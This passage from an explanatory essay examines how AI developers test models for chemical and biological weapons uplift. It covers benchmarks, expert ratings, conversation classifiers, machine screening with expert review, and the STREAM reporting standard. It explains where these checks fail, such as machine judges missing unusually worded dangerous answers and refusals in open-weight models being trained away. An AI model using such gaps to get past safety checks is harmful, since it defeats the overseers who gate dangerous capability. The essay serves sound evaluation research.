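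| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, June 2025) | The chemistry part of WMDP | Answer key |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | No chemistry test, going by the names of its benchmarks | Machine judges for some of the biology |

Reed and colleagues looked only at benchmarks, and Google and OpenAI may have had other evidence, such as red teaming. Even so, the tests called "ChemBio" contain strikingly little chemistry.

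Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to Reflection. All five of its automated tests for Mythos 5.1 were about biology, and its evidence on chemistry came from experts. They generally worked with a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and rated how much it helped from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 a world-leading expert. They also rated how feasible the resulting scenario was, from 0 to 3.

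Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, judging it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score that none of them gave. Anthropic doesn't explain the disagreement, and the possible reasons have very different implications. The third expert may have chosen a harder scenario, asked less effective questions, or known enough to recognize flaws in answers that had impressed the other two.

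What the reviewers reported about the model generally gives some support to the last possibility. They found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans. A machine judge that reads only the finished plan would have to catch them without questioning the model.

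Anthropic has become less confident in one of its machine-scored biology tests and intends to drop it from later reports. The automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work.

With expert ratings, as with Beam's 62.4%, a reader needs to know what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after teams used the model to write research reports, none of which graders scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the company's higher danger threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but wanted to know what score would have triggered it. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a model crossing the threshold.

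Anthropic at least publishes enough for people to have this argument. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's report on a model from earlier in 2026 "stingy" by comparison.

### Releasing a model that may be dangerous

A developer doesn't always have to know whether its model is dangerous before releasing it. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 would significantly help someone make known weapons, but it assumes so and relies on safeguards such as classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic makes the same assumption about that model, partly because the model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1.

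Once a company assumes that the model has the knowledge, it needs evidence on whether the safeguards will stop people from extracting it. The attempt standard suits that question, and the judge doesn't need to know much chemistry to apply it.

The approach can block legitimate users' questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says these safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. The announcement names safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology, so it doesn't show how the company treats questions about chemistry.

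Reflection can't rely on safeguards to the same extent, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train its refusals away. McCaslin and colleagues note that releasing such a model is often irreversible. The risk assessment therefore has to depend more on evidence about what the model knows, and a single multiple-choice test seems to provide rather little of it.

### Screening by machine, then review by experts

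One compromise is to have a machine screen every answer and pass the worrying ones to experts, as Gupta and colleagues suggested for plans. Suppose a search produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous. The machine flags 90 of those, plus 5.8% of the harmless ones, the false positive rate Mu found for JADES. The experts then have 664 answers to read, which takes about 111 hours at 10 minutes each, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. They discard the 574 false alarms and confirm 90 of the 100 dangerous answers.

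This is a very good trade-off if the machine catches 90 of the dangerous answers. But suppose it catches only 40, because it misses workable procedures that are worded unusually. The experts then read 614 answers, discard the same 574 false alarms and confirm 40 dangerous answers. They report a rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%, even though they made no mistakes.

The experts could not tell which of these two machines they had from the answers they were given. Their verdicts show how many of the flagged answers were false alarms, but nobody reads the 60 answers that were missed. A second panel of experts would not help if it read the same 614 answers.

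Missed answers are most serious when the machine misses all of them. If a model gives five dangerous answers, all of a kind that the machine doesn't recognise, the experts will confirm none, and the developer can truthfully announce that specialists reviewed the results and found nothing. If the experts confirm 40 dangerous answers, the developer already knows it has a problem, and finding the other 60 probably wouldn't change its decision.

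Screening followed by expert review is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, while the reverse is true of an easy knowledge test.

Experts can directly estimate how many dangerous answers the machine misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the second case above, 60 of the 9,386 unflagged answers are dangerous, and a random sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 85% of the time. The sample becomes less informative as dangerous answers become rarer. If experts read $n$ random answers and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly $3/n$, so a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 94 dangerous answers among the unflagged ones.

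A team can also limit the first filter to obviously useless answers, so that it is unlikely to remove anything dangerous. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, put 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons to a model in several versions. They set aside refusals and obvious nonsense, such as answers in which the model had mistaken the bacterium *Brucella* for Brussels sprouts. Fifteen experts then rated the remaining 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept them.

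Each expert had 200 to 400 answers to rate, so each answer had roughly three to six raters. Ackerman and colleagues thought that open-ended answers ruled out automatic scoring altogether. That seems too strong given the later results with rubrics, but their prompts had no reference answers for a machine to compare against. Their study shows that experts can rate about a thousand answers, but covering everything an automated search produces would take much more work.

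### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes these judgements hard to check, though there are often good reasons for it. A rubric for a weapon procedure can be as hazardous to publish as an answer key, and attackers can use published results to choose a model. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of their model because it refused so little.

Secrecy can affect the evaluation itself as well as the published account of it. Nemesys Insights wrote the rubric for Reflection's biology trial and left out several key indicators to keep it from being hazardous. This precaution is reasonable, but a plan could omit the corresponding steps or get them wrong and still score well.

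Readers often can't tell what a private test measured, let alone whether the grading was right. Reed and colleagues cite a set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. The company's description doesn't make clear whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning, or whether a general answer was enough.

Thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is public only in a redacted version, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to compare one report's verdict with the next.

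McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer that has to withhold a hazardous detail could show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They argue for outside scrutiny using examples from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck's concealment of data about the painkiller Vioxx.

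Outside review has some precedent in AI. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites SecureBio's assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report as a good example of what an outsider can do with access to the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions. The same paper agrees with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic disclosed no outside check of it. For other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, the company did give outsiders a near-final version to test.

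### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how the developer ran the model, the results, the comparison with human performance and the conclusions.

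If people graded the answers, the report should describe their qualifications, how many there were, how the developer recruited them and what instructions they received. It should also state whether they knew which answers came from a model, how well they agreed and how they settled disagreements. If a machine graded the answers, the report should name the model, describe any changes to it and the grading process, include a sample of the instructions, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another machine.

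In an invented example of good reporting, three microbiologists regrade a random sample of 192 out of 1,920 answers. Their scores correlate at about 0.8 with the machine's, and they find no serious errors. This is reassuring about the average score but less so about rare dangerous answers, because finding no serious errors in a sample of 192 is compatible with about 30 in the full set.

The standard measures openness rather than quality. A report can get full marks for a badly flawed test if it describes the flaws, and a developer that never checked its machine judge can get full credit on that point by briefly explaining why. This disclosure is still useful, because a reader who knows that nobody checked the judge can discount its scores.

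Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the three met it in full. For each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. All three reports came out before the standard did. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, and other companies had published less or nothing.

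Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, which suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No report met the other seven. (The total is 23, probably because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives.) The missing items included sample questions, full details of how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and a statement of what result would have disproved the conclusion. Mowshowitz was still asking for something like that statement in November 2026.

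STREAM's first version doesn't cover red teaming or uplift studies. Anthropic's three chemists did expert red teaming, so a report could fully follow the standard and still include very little about the only evidence on chemistry.

### What governments can contribute

Government institutes are well suited to check hazardous evidence because they can store it securely and have no model to sell. Governments probably also employ many of the few chemists who work lawfully with chemical weapons, mostly on protection against them. Several developers already share details of their tests privately with such institutes.

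The published results of this cooperation lean towards biology, as the companies' own tests do. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 lists red teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under biological risks, and the petunia task from the UK's AISI was about plant genetics. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, was among the evaluators who wanted to replace multiple-choice tests with tasks closer to real misuse. McCaslin and colleagues see the appeal of such tasks, but point out that open-ended questions need more complicated rubrics and make grading more subjective.

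Much of this testing follows from companies' promises rather than from laws that directly require a particular test. McCaslin and colleagues trace it to the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees it, has no direct authority over whether a company releases a model.
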